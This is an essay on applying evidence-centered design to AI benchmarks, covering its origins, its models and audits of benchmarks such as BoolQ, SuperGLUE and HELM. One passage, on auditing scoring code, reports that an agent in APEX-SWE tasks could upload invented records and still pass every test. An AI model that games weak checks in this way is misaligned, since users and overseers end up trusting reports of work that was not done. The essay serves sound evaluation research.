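# Evidence-centered design as a blueprint for building AI evaluations

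## What evidence-centered design is

Evidence-centered design (ECD) is a method of building tests. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed it in the second half of the 1990s at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The designer first decides what people will want to say about a test taker based on the results, then identifies the behaviour that would support such a statement, and finally designs tasks that would bring out that behaviour.

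People who evaluate AI models have much the same problem as school examiners. Evaluators see what a model does on some tasks and want to know what it can do on others. But Mislevy and his colleagues developed ECD for human test takers, and most of its vocabulary comes from schools.

### A test as an argument from imperfect evidence

Zieky (2014), in *An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development*, often uses the test for a driving licence as an example. An examiner watches a learner drive for a short while, but the licensing agency wants to know whether the learner can drive competently in general. Competence at driving is a construct, an attribute that the makers of a test want to measure but nobody can observe directly. Reading comprehension is another, since an onlooker can rarely tell from watching pupils read whether they understand the page.

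Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of test scores, so the same road test could be a sound basis for issuing ordinary licences but a poor one for hiring ambulance drivers. This definition goes back to the psychologist Samuel Messick.

Messick also set out the order of work, in a 1994 passage that Mislevy and Riconscente (2005) quote near the beginning of *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*. The designer first asks which knowledge, skills or other attributes the test should assess, then what behaviours would reveal them, and then what tasks or situations would bring those behaviours out. In the driving test, one attribute is knowing the rules of the road, one behaviour that reveals it is stopping smoothly at a stop sign, and the task is driving a route with a stop sign on it. Stopping smoothly also shows that the learner can work the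 brakes, so a single behaviour can be evidence of more than one attribute.

The conclusion is still uncertain. Mislevy and Haertel, in *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing*, call assessment "an argument from imperfect evidence". Mislevy and Riconscente explain the idea with a court case in which a witness saw the defendant in a red car shortly after a red car was stolen. The sighting supports the charge but doesn't prove it, because a friend may have lent her a different red car that day.

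ECD takes its names for the parts of such an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is what one wants to conclude, the data are what one observed, and the warrant is the reason the data support the claim. Zieky illustrates them with an aspiring firefighter who drags a 200-pound dummy 45 feet through a smoke-filled hallway within a time limit. The claim is that the candidate has the strength and speed for the job, and the warrant is that the task copies important physical parts of the job under realistic conditions. This warrant is nearly self-evident, but an intelligence test that has people repeat strings of random numbers needs a far more elaborate one to explain why doing so shows intelligence.

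Messick identified two main sources of invalidity, and Mislevy (2003), in *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment*, treats both as alternative explanations of a performance. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a learner who knows the traffic rules may fail the written test because its language is hard. The second is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a learner may pass a driving test on quiet streets in dry weather but be unable to cope with a motorway at night.

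### Where the method came from

Mislevy (1950–2025) was a statistician who worked on testing and joined ETS in 1984. *Obituary* (Levy and Almond, 2025) dates the start of ECD to 1995, when Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond began a series of conversations in Mislevy's office. They wanted a language that could describe tests ranging from the GRE to new simulations such as HyDrive, in which trainees troubleshoot aircraft hydraulics. Cheaper computing was about to let examiners record far more of what a test taker did, and schools were moving towards standards that covered several aspects of a skill. Designers needed to know when such a test needed new methods and when well-studied ones would do. *On the Structure of Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) sets out the framework that came out of these conversations.

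According to Mislevy and Riconscente, the method builds on work in expert systems (programs that reason from specialist knowledge), software design and legal argument. Legal argument mattered a good deal to Mislevy. Levy and Almond recount that Mislevy saw the central inference of any test as a matter of Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising a belief in light of data. But the evidence scholar David Schum convinced Mislevy that probability was not enough, because a statistical model covers only the possibilities its makers thought to include, and an explanation nobody considered may undo its conclusion. Mislevy's later work turned to the social and cultural side of ability.

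Mislevy and Haertel report that an anonymous reviewer asked whether ECD was just new words for what people were already doing. Zieky, who worked in test development at ETS when ECD was introduced there, partly agrees. Good test developers had always settled a test's purpose, chosen the skills to measure and written detailed specifications, and ECD formalises, documents and extends those habits. By Zieky's account, it adds little to an established test that only needs new questions of the same kind. It helps most with constructs that nobody has measured before, and many people who evaluate AI are trying to measure such constructs.

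### The five layers

ECD divides the work on a test into five layers, an idea that Mislevy and Riconscente take from architecture and computer networks. A building's furniture changes far more often than its pillars, and different people are responsible for each. The layers of a test also need different specialists, who must pass on their results in a form the next group can use.

| Layer | The work | The product |
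|---|---|---|
| Domain analysis | Studying the field: its concepts, tools, typical situations and standards of good work | Lists of concepts and standards, surveys of tasks, descriptions of good and poor performance |
| Domain modeling | Writing out the argument of the test in plain prose | Argument diagrams, design patterns, a mock score report |
| Conceptual assessment framework | Turning the argument into technical specifications | A blueprint made up of several linked models |
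| Assessment implementation | Building the pieces | Finished tasks, scoring guides with examples, scoring software, statistical models fitted to trial data |
| Assessment delivery | Giving the test, scoring it and reporting | Responses, scores and reports |

Domain analysis can change what a test measures. *Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2003) describes a prototype licensing test for dental hygienists. For this test, researchers recorded hygienists with different levels of expertise working through cases. Novices usually noticed the cues in any one record, such as a shadow on an X-ray, but often failed to form hypotheses that drew on several records. The designers then defined the attributes in the test to capture such differences. A team that had started by writing questions about X-rays could easily have missed the novices' difficulty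 in combining records.

In the domain modeling layer, designers and subject experts may fill in a design pattern, a form with a slot for each part of the argument. One slot holds the skill of main interest. Another lists other knowledge a task might demand, because a lack of that knowledge could also explain a bad answer. Zieky also recommends drafting the score report at this stage, before any task exists. A licensing agency may want only a pass or a fail, but learners who fail will want to know why. Each score added to the report is another claim that the test must support with evidence.

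The conceptual assessment framework is a set of models that forms the technical core of ECD. Implementation and delivery are closer to what most people think of as making a test. ECD splits delivery into four processes, from selecting a task to summing up the scores.

Designers rarely go through the layers once and in order. If writers repeatedly fail to devise tasks for a claim within their time and budget, the designers must go back and revise the claim. Zieky adds that changes in the first two layers cost less than changes made after the client has paid for questions.

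### The models in the blueprint

Mislevy and Riconscente divide the conceptual assessment framework into a student model, an evidence model, a task model and an assembly model. An earlier report, *On the roles of task model variables in assessment design* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 1999), also lists a presentation model. To illustrate what each model contributes, suppose a teacher gives a class twelve subtraction problems to find out which pupils need more lessons on borrowing. In 52 − 38, for example, a pupil borrows by taking a ten from the 50 so as to subtract 8 from 12.

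The competency model lists the attributes to infer and how they relate. It is also called the student model or proficiency model, although Shute, in *The Essence of ECD*, keeps "student model" for the version that holds current beliefs about one learner. It may contain a single variable, as for the verbal part of the GRE, or a network of them. Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues point out that dividing the model into more variables gives more detailed feedback but less accuracy on each one. Suppose the teacher's model has one variable, "subtraction", and two pupils each get nine problems right. One misses the three that require borrowing across a zero, as in 402 − 138, and the other makes three careless slips. They receive the same result, so the teacher cannot tell which pupil needs the lesson.

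The evidence model has two halves. The first scores the test taker's work using evidence rules, which turn a work product (whatever the test taker leaves behind) into observables (the scored features of that product). For a multiple-choice question on the GRE, a simple rule marks the response correct if the chosen option matches the answer key and incorrect otherwise. The teacher's test needs a more detailed rule. A pupil who answers 26 to 52 − 38 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column and never borrowed, while a pupil who answers 15 has probably borrowed properly and then miscounted 12 − 8. If the rule recorded only right and wrong, both pupils would get the same score, and the second would be sent to a lesson on borrowing, which that pupil already knows how to do.

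The second half accumulates the evidence using the measurement model, a statistical model that links observables to the attributes in the competency model. It specifies p(x | θ), the probability of scored responses x from a person whose level of the attribute is θ. The examiner needs p(θ | x), the probability of each level given the responses, and uses Bayesian inference to calculate it. Simple totals are a rough substitute. According to Mislevy and Riconscente, they suffice when all the questions give more or less independent evidence about the same proficiency. Otherwise they can mislead. Suppose that only four of the twelve problems require borrowing, and that the teacher counts 60 per cent of the total as a pass in borrowing. A pupil who cannot borrow but gets the other eight right scores 67 per cent and passes.

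A task model describes a family of tasks that elicit the same kind of evidence. It specifies which features every task must have, which ones writers may vary, and what the test taker will produce. A task model for borrowing would be too broad if it allowed any subtraction of three-digit numbers in which the last digit of the first is smaller than the last digit of the second. It would allow 302 − 299, which a child can solve by counting up from 299, so a correct answer would not be evidence of borrowing. Shute gives a similar warning using tennis. Rafael Nadal won far more on clay than on grass or hard courts, so an assessor who saw only his matches on grass would rate his game too low, and one who saw only those on clay might rate it too high.

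The presentation model covers how a task reaches the test taker and how the test taker replies, such as on paper or a screen, with a pencil or a keyboard. Mislevy and Riconscente put the materials and the setting under the task model instead, so the boundary between the two models is partly a matter of preference. If the school moves the teacher's problems to a tablet that displays each one on a single line, and the pupils have no scrap paper, they must hold the borrowed ten in their heads. Some will fail because they forget it, and the teacher will wrongly conclude that they cannot borrow.

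Finally, the assembly model specifies how many tasks of each kind go into the test and how accurately the test must measure each attribute. If eleven of the twelve problems involve ordinary borrowing and only one involves borrowing across a zero, the teacher has a single answer, which could be a slip or a lucky guess, to show whether the student can borrow across a zero.

A fault in any one of these models is enough to spoil the conclusion. That is why Levy and Almond treat developing the tasks, scoring and statistics together as a hallmark of ECD. But even a coherent blueprint does not establish validity. Zieky stresses that test developers must still gather evidence from outside the design, such as expert judgments of the tasks and comparisons of scores with other measures. For example, the teacher could watch a few of the pupils whom the test picked out do subtraction.

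### The usual order of work in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. Builders often work in the reverse order from ECD. They collect questions with known answers, perhaps from exam papers or websites, run models on them and report the percentage correct, and only then label the result with the name of an ability, such as "reasoning". *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) describes a typical benchmark as question-answer pairs that anyone can use to check a model, and adds that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain. The paper therefore interprets its own scores as a record of performance and makes no claim about underlying competence.

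Such caution is reasonable when an ability label is chosen after the data are collected. In *Introduction to the Biomass Project*, which describes a prototype science test for the end of high school, Steinberg, Mislevy and colleagues (2003) wanted to ground their constructs in more than a "tendency to do well on certain kinds of tasks". When a benchmark is labelled late, that tendency may be the only basis for its label. The benchmark may also lack a list of alternative explanations for its scores, because nobody wrote down the argument those explanations would challenge. For example, a model might do well because the questions and answers were in its training data, or badly because the scoring software did not recognise the format of its correct answer.

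A design can start from existing tasks, as long as someone then connects the tasks to evidence and the evidence to claims. Zieky reports that some test developers successfully work backwards from good examples, and Mislevy and Riconscente allow a design to begin from the situations in which people need to do well. Not all AI benchmarks begin with a dataset. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on second-language education, bases its framework of competencies partly on an analysis of the tasks that language teachers do.

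So far, developers have used ECD in AI work mostly to control what language models generate for human learners. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) surveys such projects, including ones that generate test questions, feedback on physics problems and assessment by conversation. Researchers have also adapted the framework to language benchmarks, where the models are the test takers.

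Suppose a software company wants to know whether a coding agent, a language model that can read, run and edit code on its own, can diagnose faults in an unfamiliar program. In each task, the agent receives a faulty program and has to locate the fault and explain its cause. The company will use the results to decide how far its engineers can rely on the agent's diagnoses, so it needs a claim about programs that are not in the test.

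## Auditing language benchmarks with the framework

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapted ECD to natural language processing (NLP) as Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD), a framework for building benchmarks and examining existing ones. They argue that benchmark designers often choose datasets and scoring methods based on assumptions that nobody has stated or tested. To show what the framework can uncover, they used it to audit three well-known benchmarks.

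### Five modules and twenty questions

ECBD has five modules, each of which corresponds to a model in ECD's conceptual assessment framework. Liu and colleagues call them modules to avoid confusion, because "model" in NLP usually means a language model. They also renamed the task model the content module, because "task" in NLP usually means a whole category of problem, such as question answering.

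| ECD model | ECBD module | What designers specify |
|---|---|---|
| Competency model | Capability | The capabilities to measure and their definitions |
| Task model | Content | The pool of available test items |
| Presentation model | Adaptation | The instructions, examples or extra training that prepare a language model for the items |
| Assembly model | Assembly | The items from the pool that go into the test |
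| Evidence model | Evidence | The way to score each response and combine the scores |

The match is not exact. Adaptation covers more than presentation because it includes fine-tuning (further training on examples), which changes the model being tested, whereas a larger font on an exam paper does not change the pupil. The content module is in one way narrower than a task model because it only describes a pool of items. This suits benchmarks built from existing datasets but is less useful for writing new items.

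Before starting on the modules, designers must state the benchmark's intended use: which systems it is for, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret them. A hospital choosing software to summarise medical records needs to measure different things from a linguist comparing language models with people.

Designers must then describe, justify and support their choices in every module. Suppose they score each generated text 1 if it is fluent and 0 if it isn't. They describe the scoring rule and justify it by explaining why the scores should capture fluency. That explanation is only a hypothesis, so they must also support it, for example with an experiment that compares the scores with human judgments.

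Looking for evidence to support a design choice can also show that the choice was bad. Liu and colleagues cite work by Blodgett and others on stereotyping benchmarks, which found that some test items contained plain facts, such as that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and has a mostly Muslim population. A model may prefer such a sentence because it has learned the facts, so its preference is poor evidence of stereotyping.

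Liu and colleagues turn these demands into a worksheet of 20 questions. Two concern the intended use. The capability, content, adaptation and assembly modules have three each, one each for describing, justifying and supporting. The evidence module has six, three for each of its halves. Designers can fill in the worksheet as they work, and outsiders can fill it in from a benchmark's documentation. One question, whether the systems under test could possess the capability at all, goes beyond the usual matters of documentation.

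### The audits of BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM

BoolQ (2019) is a reading comprehension dataset of yes/no questions from real users. SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight existing datasets into a test of general language understanding. HELM (2022), short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is meant to assess models "in their totality". It had fifteen datasets when its paper first appeared. Both SuperGLUE and HELM include BoolQ.

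For each benchmark, one team member read the paper that introduced it, then reread the paper while filling in the worksheet. At least two others checked the answers against the paper. The team discussed any ambiguities, including those in the worksheet's questions, until they agreed.

They found little in any of the three papers about who should use the benchmark or what to do with the results. HELM's creators explicitly left users to choose the scenarios and metrics relevant to their own case. *SuperGLUE* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) does state a goal, to provide a simple, robust metric for any method that can handle a broad range of language understanding tasks. This specifies which systems to test, but not what decision a score should inform. The problem has persisted. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), which reports three newer audits of evaluation resources, found that documentation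 was clearer about where data came from than about who should use the evaluation.

In the capability module, SuperGLUE's weak point is how it connects specific abilities to general language understanding. Its COPA dataset tests "causal reasoning", but the SuperGLUE paper never defines this ability or explains how it contributes to language understanding, so a reader cannot tell what a poor COPA result implies about a model's grasp of language. The HELM paper is more explicit. It breaks "practical utility" down into seven qualities, including accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers), and explains why a useful system needs them. But it describes accuracy as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which leaves no independent definition for judging whether those metrics measure accuracy well. It also treats fairness, bias and toxicity as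 measurable without knowledge of the wider social context, although earlier research suggests that what counts as unfair or toxic often depends on that context.

The clearest example of a missing warrant comes from the content module. HELM uses BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things. BoolQ's creators did not design its questions to bring out bias, and Liu and colleagues found no argument or evidence that the questions would do so. BoolQ also counts toward SuperGLUE's score for language understanding, and the *BoolQ* page in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of ready-made evaluations, lists it under "Reasoning". A dataset may well provide evidence about several capabilities, but each one needs its own argument.

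Wang and colleagues chose datasets for SuperGLUE that tested a system's ability to understand and reason about English text. They received about 30 proposals after a public call, and turned many down because of licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that most of the submitted tasks had to be left out because BERT, a leading language model of the time, already did as well as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. Leaving them out made sense for a leaderboard meant to tell strong models apart. But as a result, the benchmark tended to omit the parts of language understanding that the models of 2019 had already mastered, and its scores would not reflect those parts.

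Only HELM prescribed a method for adapting models. Its creators put the same five worked examples in the prompt for every item in a dataset and for every model. BoolQ and SuperGLUE left the choice to users, in SuperGLUE's case because it was meant to test any method. Two teams may therefore report scores from models they prepared quite differently, so Liu and colleagues recommend that users report how they adapted their models. HELM's fixed prompt removes this difference, but some models may still score badly because they handle its format poorly.

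The papers discuss their assembly choices even less. HELM uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset but does not explain exactly how they were picked. BoolQ mentions dividing its questions into training, development and test sets, but not how the test questions were chosen. SuperGLUE keeps the divisions that came with its datasets and gives no reason for doing so.

In the evidence module, benchmark papers often defended a metric by calling it "standard" or "default", or by saying that it followed prior work, which doesn't explain why the metric captures the capability in question. New metrics didn't come with much more justification. HELM measures social bias by counting words in a model's output that it associates with particular groups, such as the surnames "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people. It then compares the counts with a uniform distribution, in which every group appears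 equally often. The paper gives the word lists but says little about why it covers these groups, or why equal counts are the right standard. Suppose a model summarises news articles that are mostly about Hispanic politicians. Faithful summaries would contain more Hispanic surnames than others, and the metric would treat the imbalance as bias.

Overall, Liu and colleagues found plenty of description, less justification and very little evidence of validity. This is mainly a finding about how people write papers. A metric chosen out of habit may still be good, and an audit of documents cannot determine whether it is. The sample is also small, and the benchmarks overlap because BoolQ is part of the other two. The people who filled in the worksheets had invented the framework and were still clarifying its questions as they worked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed or misread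 passages, and that they did not consult the benchmarks' websites or code.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a much larger review by different researchers, provides a check on some of these findings. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, then screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522. On a test sample of 50 articles, its F1 score against human decisions was 84 per cent (F1 penalises both missed articles and false alarms). Twenty-nine expert reviewers then went through the 522 by hand and kept 445.

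One reviewer coded each article with a detailed questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and metrics, and its creators' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the result. Several of the questionnaire's items address points similar to the three audits' findings, although the questionnaire was not based on ECBD.

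| Concern in the three audits | Closest figures from the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Poorly defined capabilities | 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested |
| Reuse of data made for another purpose | 42.6% take at least some items from existing benchmarks |
| Unexplained choice of items | 12.3% use only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% use some |
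| Metrics chosen by custom | 81.3% use exact matching, at least in part |
| Little evidence of validity | 53.4% present evidence that the benchmark measures what it should |

The review only partly supports the concern about definitions. Most benchmark creators define what they measure, but nearly half of the definitions have many competing alternatives or no clear consensus. Most benchmarks that measure something with several parts report a score for each part. However, the reviewers did not record whether the creators explained how the parts add up to the whole, which was the problem with causal reasoning in SuperGLUE.

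Reused data and customary metrics are common, but the figures don't show how often people use them without good reason. Exact matching, for example, gives credit only when a response is identical to the expected answer, which is sensible for a multiple-choice question. It is more telling that only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, because without them a reader cannot tell whether a small lead on a leaderboard is more than luck.

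Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 per cent of benchmarks present evidence of validity. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that such evidence is rare, because Bean and colleagues applied a looser standard. They counted, for example, creators who suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Nearly half of the benchmarks did not meet even this standard. ECBD calls for support in every module, so a benchmark could easily count towards the 53.4 per cent and still leave most of the worksheet's support questions blank.

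Two of the ECBD findings remain largely untested because the questionnaire had no items on a benchmark's intended users or on whether its creators prescribed a way to adapt models. The reviewers judged that the claims in the results were consistent with the scope of the creators' own definition in about 96 per cent of cases, which is more favourable than the three audits might lead one to expect. It seems that many creators stay within their definitions, and that the weakness lies in the definitions or in the link from definition to task.

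These percentages are imprecise. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They probably disagreed more about judgments, such as whether a definition is contested, than about simple facts, such as which metric a paper uses. The review also leaves out benchmarks, some of them influential, that companies released without publishing at one of the six conferences.

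Bean and colleagues also examined one benchmark in detail, GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch, described clearly what they were testing, and noted that arithmetic mistakes could hide good reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculation into the scoring, so that every model had the same help. They point out that models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but that conclusions about logical reasoning need a further argument.

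### Audits of items and code

Both the worksheet audits and the larger review relied on published papers, but some faults show up only when someone examines the items or the scoring software. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper whose contributors include Ziang Xiao, one of the researchers behind ECBD, gives an example from a test of basic deduction in bAbI, an older set of language tasks. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of.

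The researchers grouped the items according to which models got them right, and the groups matched the answers almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another, while nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items shared a third. If the items measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should make no difference, so the scores seem to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name. Readers could not have learned this from the benchmark's description, and it is the sort of evidence that belongs under "support" in ECBD's content module.

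Going through a collection of benchmarks by hand takes a long time when it contains tens of thousands of items. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds items relevant to a use described in ordinary words. When they changed a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of relevant items dropped sharply. A company that writes its software in Go therefore has reason to be wary of a general "programming" score.

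Scoring code deserves particular attention when a benchmark tests agents, which act over many steps and leave behind files or changes to a system. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na, and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests for all 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and found that in 13 of them an agent could alter established data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check, for example, that the script runs and that it writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals, so an agent could upload invented records and pass. Adding one check caught three altered scripts that had passed all six tests.

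*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applies a checklist to ten agent benchmarks, assessing whether their tasks are valid, whether their way of judging success is valid, and how well they report their results. Such audits can also go wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes seven faults in the software for one such audit, six that were already in the code and one introduced during a repair. The software produced plausible numbers long before its scoring was trustworthy, so a clean result could have meant only that the audit had checked the wrong things.

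None of this work tests whether ECBD helps people build better benchmarks. Liu and colleagues proposed user studies as a next step. Reviews such as *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) list ECBD among the rigorous approaches to benchmark design, but by late 2026 nobody appears to have published a user study of it or a benchmark built with its worksheet. Researchers working on related tools have consulted practitioners. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reports a survey in which 49 published researchers gave their views on a checklist of 55 criteria, and Diddee and colleagues had ten NLP practitioners judge whether their tool's search results were relevant. Neither study shows that its tool leads to more valid benchmarks. A direct test would have several teams build benchmarks for the same capability, some with the ECBD worksheet and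 some without, and then compare how well the benchmarks' scores predicted models' performance on new tasks that call for that capability.

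## Defining the competency to be measured

The audits found benchmarks that named a capability without specifying what it covers. ECD designers define the capability in the competency model, before anyone writes a task. They decide what people will use the score for, how broad each attribute is, how many attributes to report and how these depend on each other. They also decide whether to treat an attribute as a cause of behaviour or only a summary of it, and where to get the list of attributes.

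### The use of the score and the breadth of the attribute

A score can be good enough for one decision but not for another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition models. When a team rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. A laboratory could have trusted the original scores to choose between two models, but a firm could not have relied on them to predict how many of its own photographs a model would mislabel.

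The consequences of mistakes also differ by setting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same classification skill has a different significance in healthcare than in entertainment recommendations.

How broadly to define the attribute is a separate choice. Many tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and feel, tell a short story in which a character has a false belief and ask what the character thinks. A designer who calls the attribute "tracking false beliefs in short stories" needs little more than a good range of stories, but calling it "theory of mind" also makes a claim about understanding emotions. Psychologists usually treat understanding emotions as a separate component, and *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that false-belief stories do not test it.

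### One attribute or several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used factor analysis to infer the number of attributes from the scores themselves. This method finds a few underlying dimensions that explain why many scores rise and fall together. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. By a rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the scores contained only one dimension, and those four benchmarks did not form a separate one.

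A three-dimensional summary of a model's other scores predicted its score on a work benchmark slightly better than their plain average did, explaining 81 per cent of the variation instead of 77. The summary did better with linear prediction methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Earlier studies of other models and tests found three or eight dimensions, and Zhu notes that the number depends as much on the rule used to count dimensions as on the data.

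Designers therefore also have to consider the intended use. A buyer comparing general-purpose models may want a single index. *L2-Bench* instead divides the design of language lessons into 12 competencies and 31 subcompetencies, so a maker of teaching software can see which parts of the work a model does badly.

When an evaluation measures several attributes, designers must also specify how each task draws on them. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, describe two common rules. The first requires every relevant skill. For example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a test taker who lacks either skill should fail. The second requires only one of the relevant skills, because the problem can be solved in several ways. Under both rules, a test taker who meets the requirement answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. One who does not meet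 it answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

### The argument for a theory of capability

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jo and Wilson argue that interpreting a score as a measure of capability requires a theory of capability.

1. A score records how a model did on particular questions under particular conditions, whereas a capability is supposed to hold beyond them.
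2. To get from one to the other, evaluators must assume something about how the capability produces answers, and about which other influences are just noise.
3. Different reasonable assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.
4. Reporting a plain average does not avoid the choice, because the average has assumptions of its own.
5. Those assumptions often fail for AI models.
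6. Evaluators should therefore state and defend the theory they are using.

The plain average rests on classical test theory, which models an observed score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is the true score and ε is an error that must average out to zero and be unrelated to ability. Item response theory, a common alternative, gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(aθ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Under this theory, two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities, depending on which questions they missed.

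To test whether the choice matters, Jo and Wilson analysed the answers of seven open-source language models to eight sets of questions, each in several phrasings. One model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its ability estimate from item response theory was lower for sarcasm, where the questions were easier. Adding a skill to the theory also changed the results. The models did badly at recommending films, and their social reasoning estimates were low under a theory that attributed this to weak social reasoning. Those estimates rose markedly when Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" as another possible explanation.

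This is good evidence that assumptions can change a conclusion, though Jo and Wilson mapped the tasks to skills themselves, as a demonstration. The ranking of the models was mostly the same under classical test theory and item response theory, so a reader who wanted only a ranking could have used the average with little loss.

The claim that AI violates the assumptions behind an average score rests on a good deal of earlier research. Models' answers change with a question's wording, its formatting and the surrounding conversation. Benchmarks usually contain only one phrasing of each question, and the same few people or the same software often wrote all the questions. Their style may push many answers in the same direction, and adding more questions in that style won't cancel the effect.

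Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a developer comparing today's version with yesterday's may not care what the score means. They accept this use but reply that people later quote such scores in other contexts, where the hidden assumptions matter. They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

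### Cause of behaviour or summary of it

A capability may be a mechanism inside a model that produces its answers, or just a convenient description of those answers. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours of language models, such as adding numbers, to specific internal mechanisms, so "addition" can plausibly name a cause. An average score on a mixed set of reasoning puzzles is only a summary unless someone finds a common mechanism behind the answers.

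Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of validity that treat this question differently.

| Account | What makes a test of reasoning valid | Freiesleben's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Borsboom) | Reasoning ability exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Too demanding, since nobody has found such a thing in language models |
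| Inferential (Messick, Kane) | Evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores and the uses they make of them | Avoids the question of existence, but gives little help in saying what reasoning is |
| Nomological (Cronbach and Meehl) | Scores relate to other measures as a theory of reasoning predicts | The best foundation for current research |

ECD belongs to the inferential tradition, so the criticism in the middle row applies to it. The competency model has a place for each attribute but no theory of what the attribute is. Freiesleben accepts that the accounts can work together, and notes that Kane thought theoretical constructs usually needed a nomological network, a web of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and things people can observe. An ECD designer could build such a network into the competency model.

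Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example, drawing on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities. In this theory, reasoning is a weighted combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. A designer would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, then combine the scores. Across many models, reasoning should correlate with working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) but, on Freiesleben's simplified network, not with emotional intelligence.

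Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either a benchmark is faulty or the theory of human abilities does not fit the models, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still new.

These checks are also weaker when they use leaderboard data. In Zhu's data, scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main dimension. If newer models tend to be better at everything, reasoning scores will correlate with working memory scores almost regardless of what the two tests measure, and a predicted lack of correlation will rarely appear. Adjusting the scores for release date, as Zhu does, would make the check stricter.

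### The Theory Trace Card

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues think that debates about validity often start too late, after a test has been built without anyone saying what the capability consists of. They call this the theory gap. To close it, they propose the Theory Trace Card, a short form to accompany tests of social and moral abilities. Its four parts describe the theory and its components, which of those components the test exercises, the task and its scoring, and the conclusions the results support, with their limits.

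One example card describes a hypothetical test in which a model reads about someone's situation and picks an emotion from a fixed list. The card uses a theory that divides empathy into sharing feelings, distinguishing oneself from others, taking another's perspective and regulating emotion. According to the card, the test covers only perspective taking, and its labels may reflect Western assumptions about emotion. A second card limits what a test of "moral reasoning" measures to judgments about fairness, one of five moral concerns in the theory behind it.

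The form takes little work, suits existing benchmarks and does not require researchers to agree on a theory. Its inventors acknowledge that it cannot show that the chosen theory is right or that a human concept applies to a machine. The empathy card also does not explain why picking the right emotion demonstrates perspective taking. A model might have learned only that "funeral" goes with "sad". ECD would require a warrant for the inference and evidence against that alternative explanation.

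### When a sample of real tasks is enough

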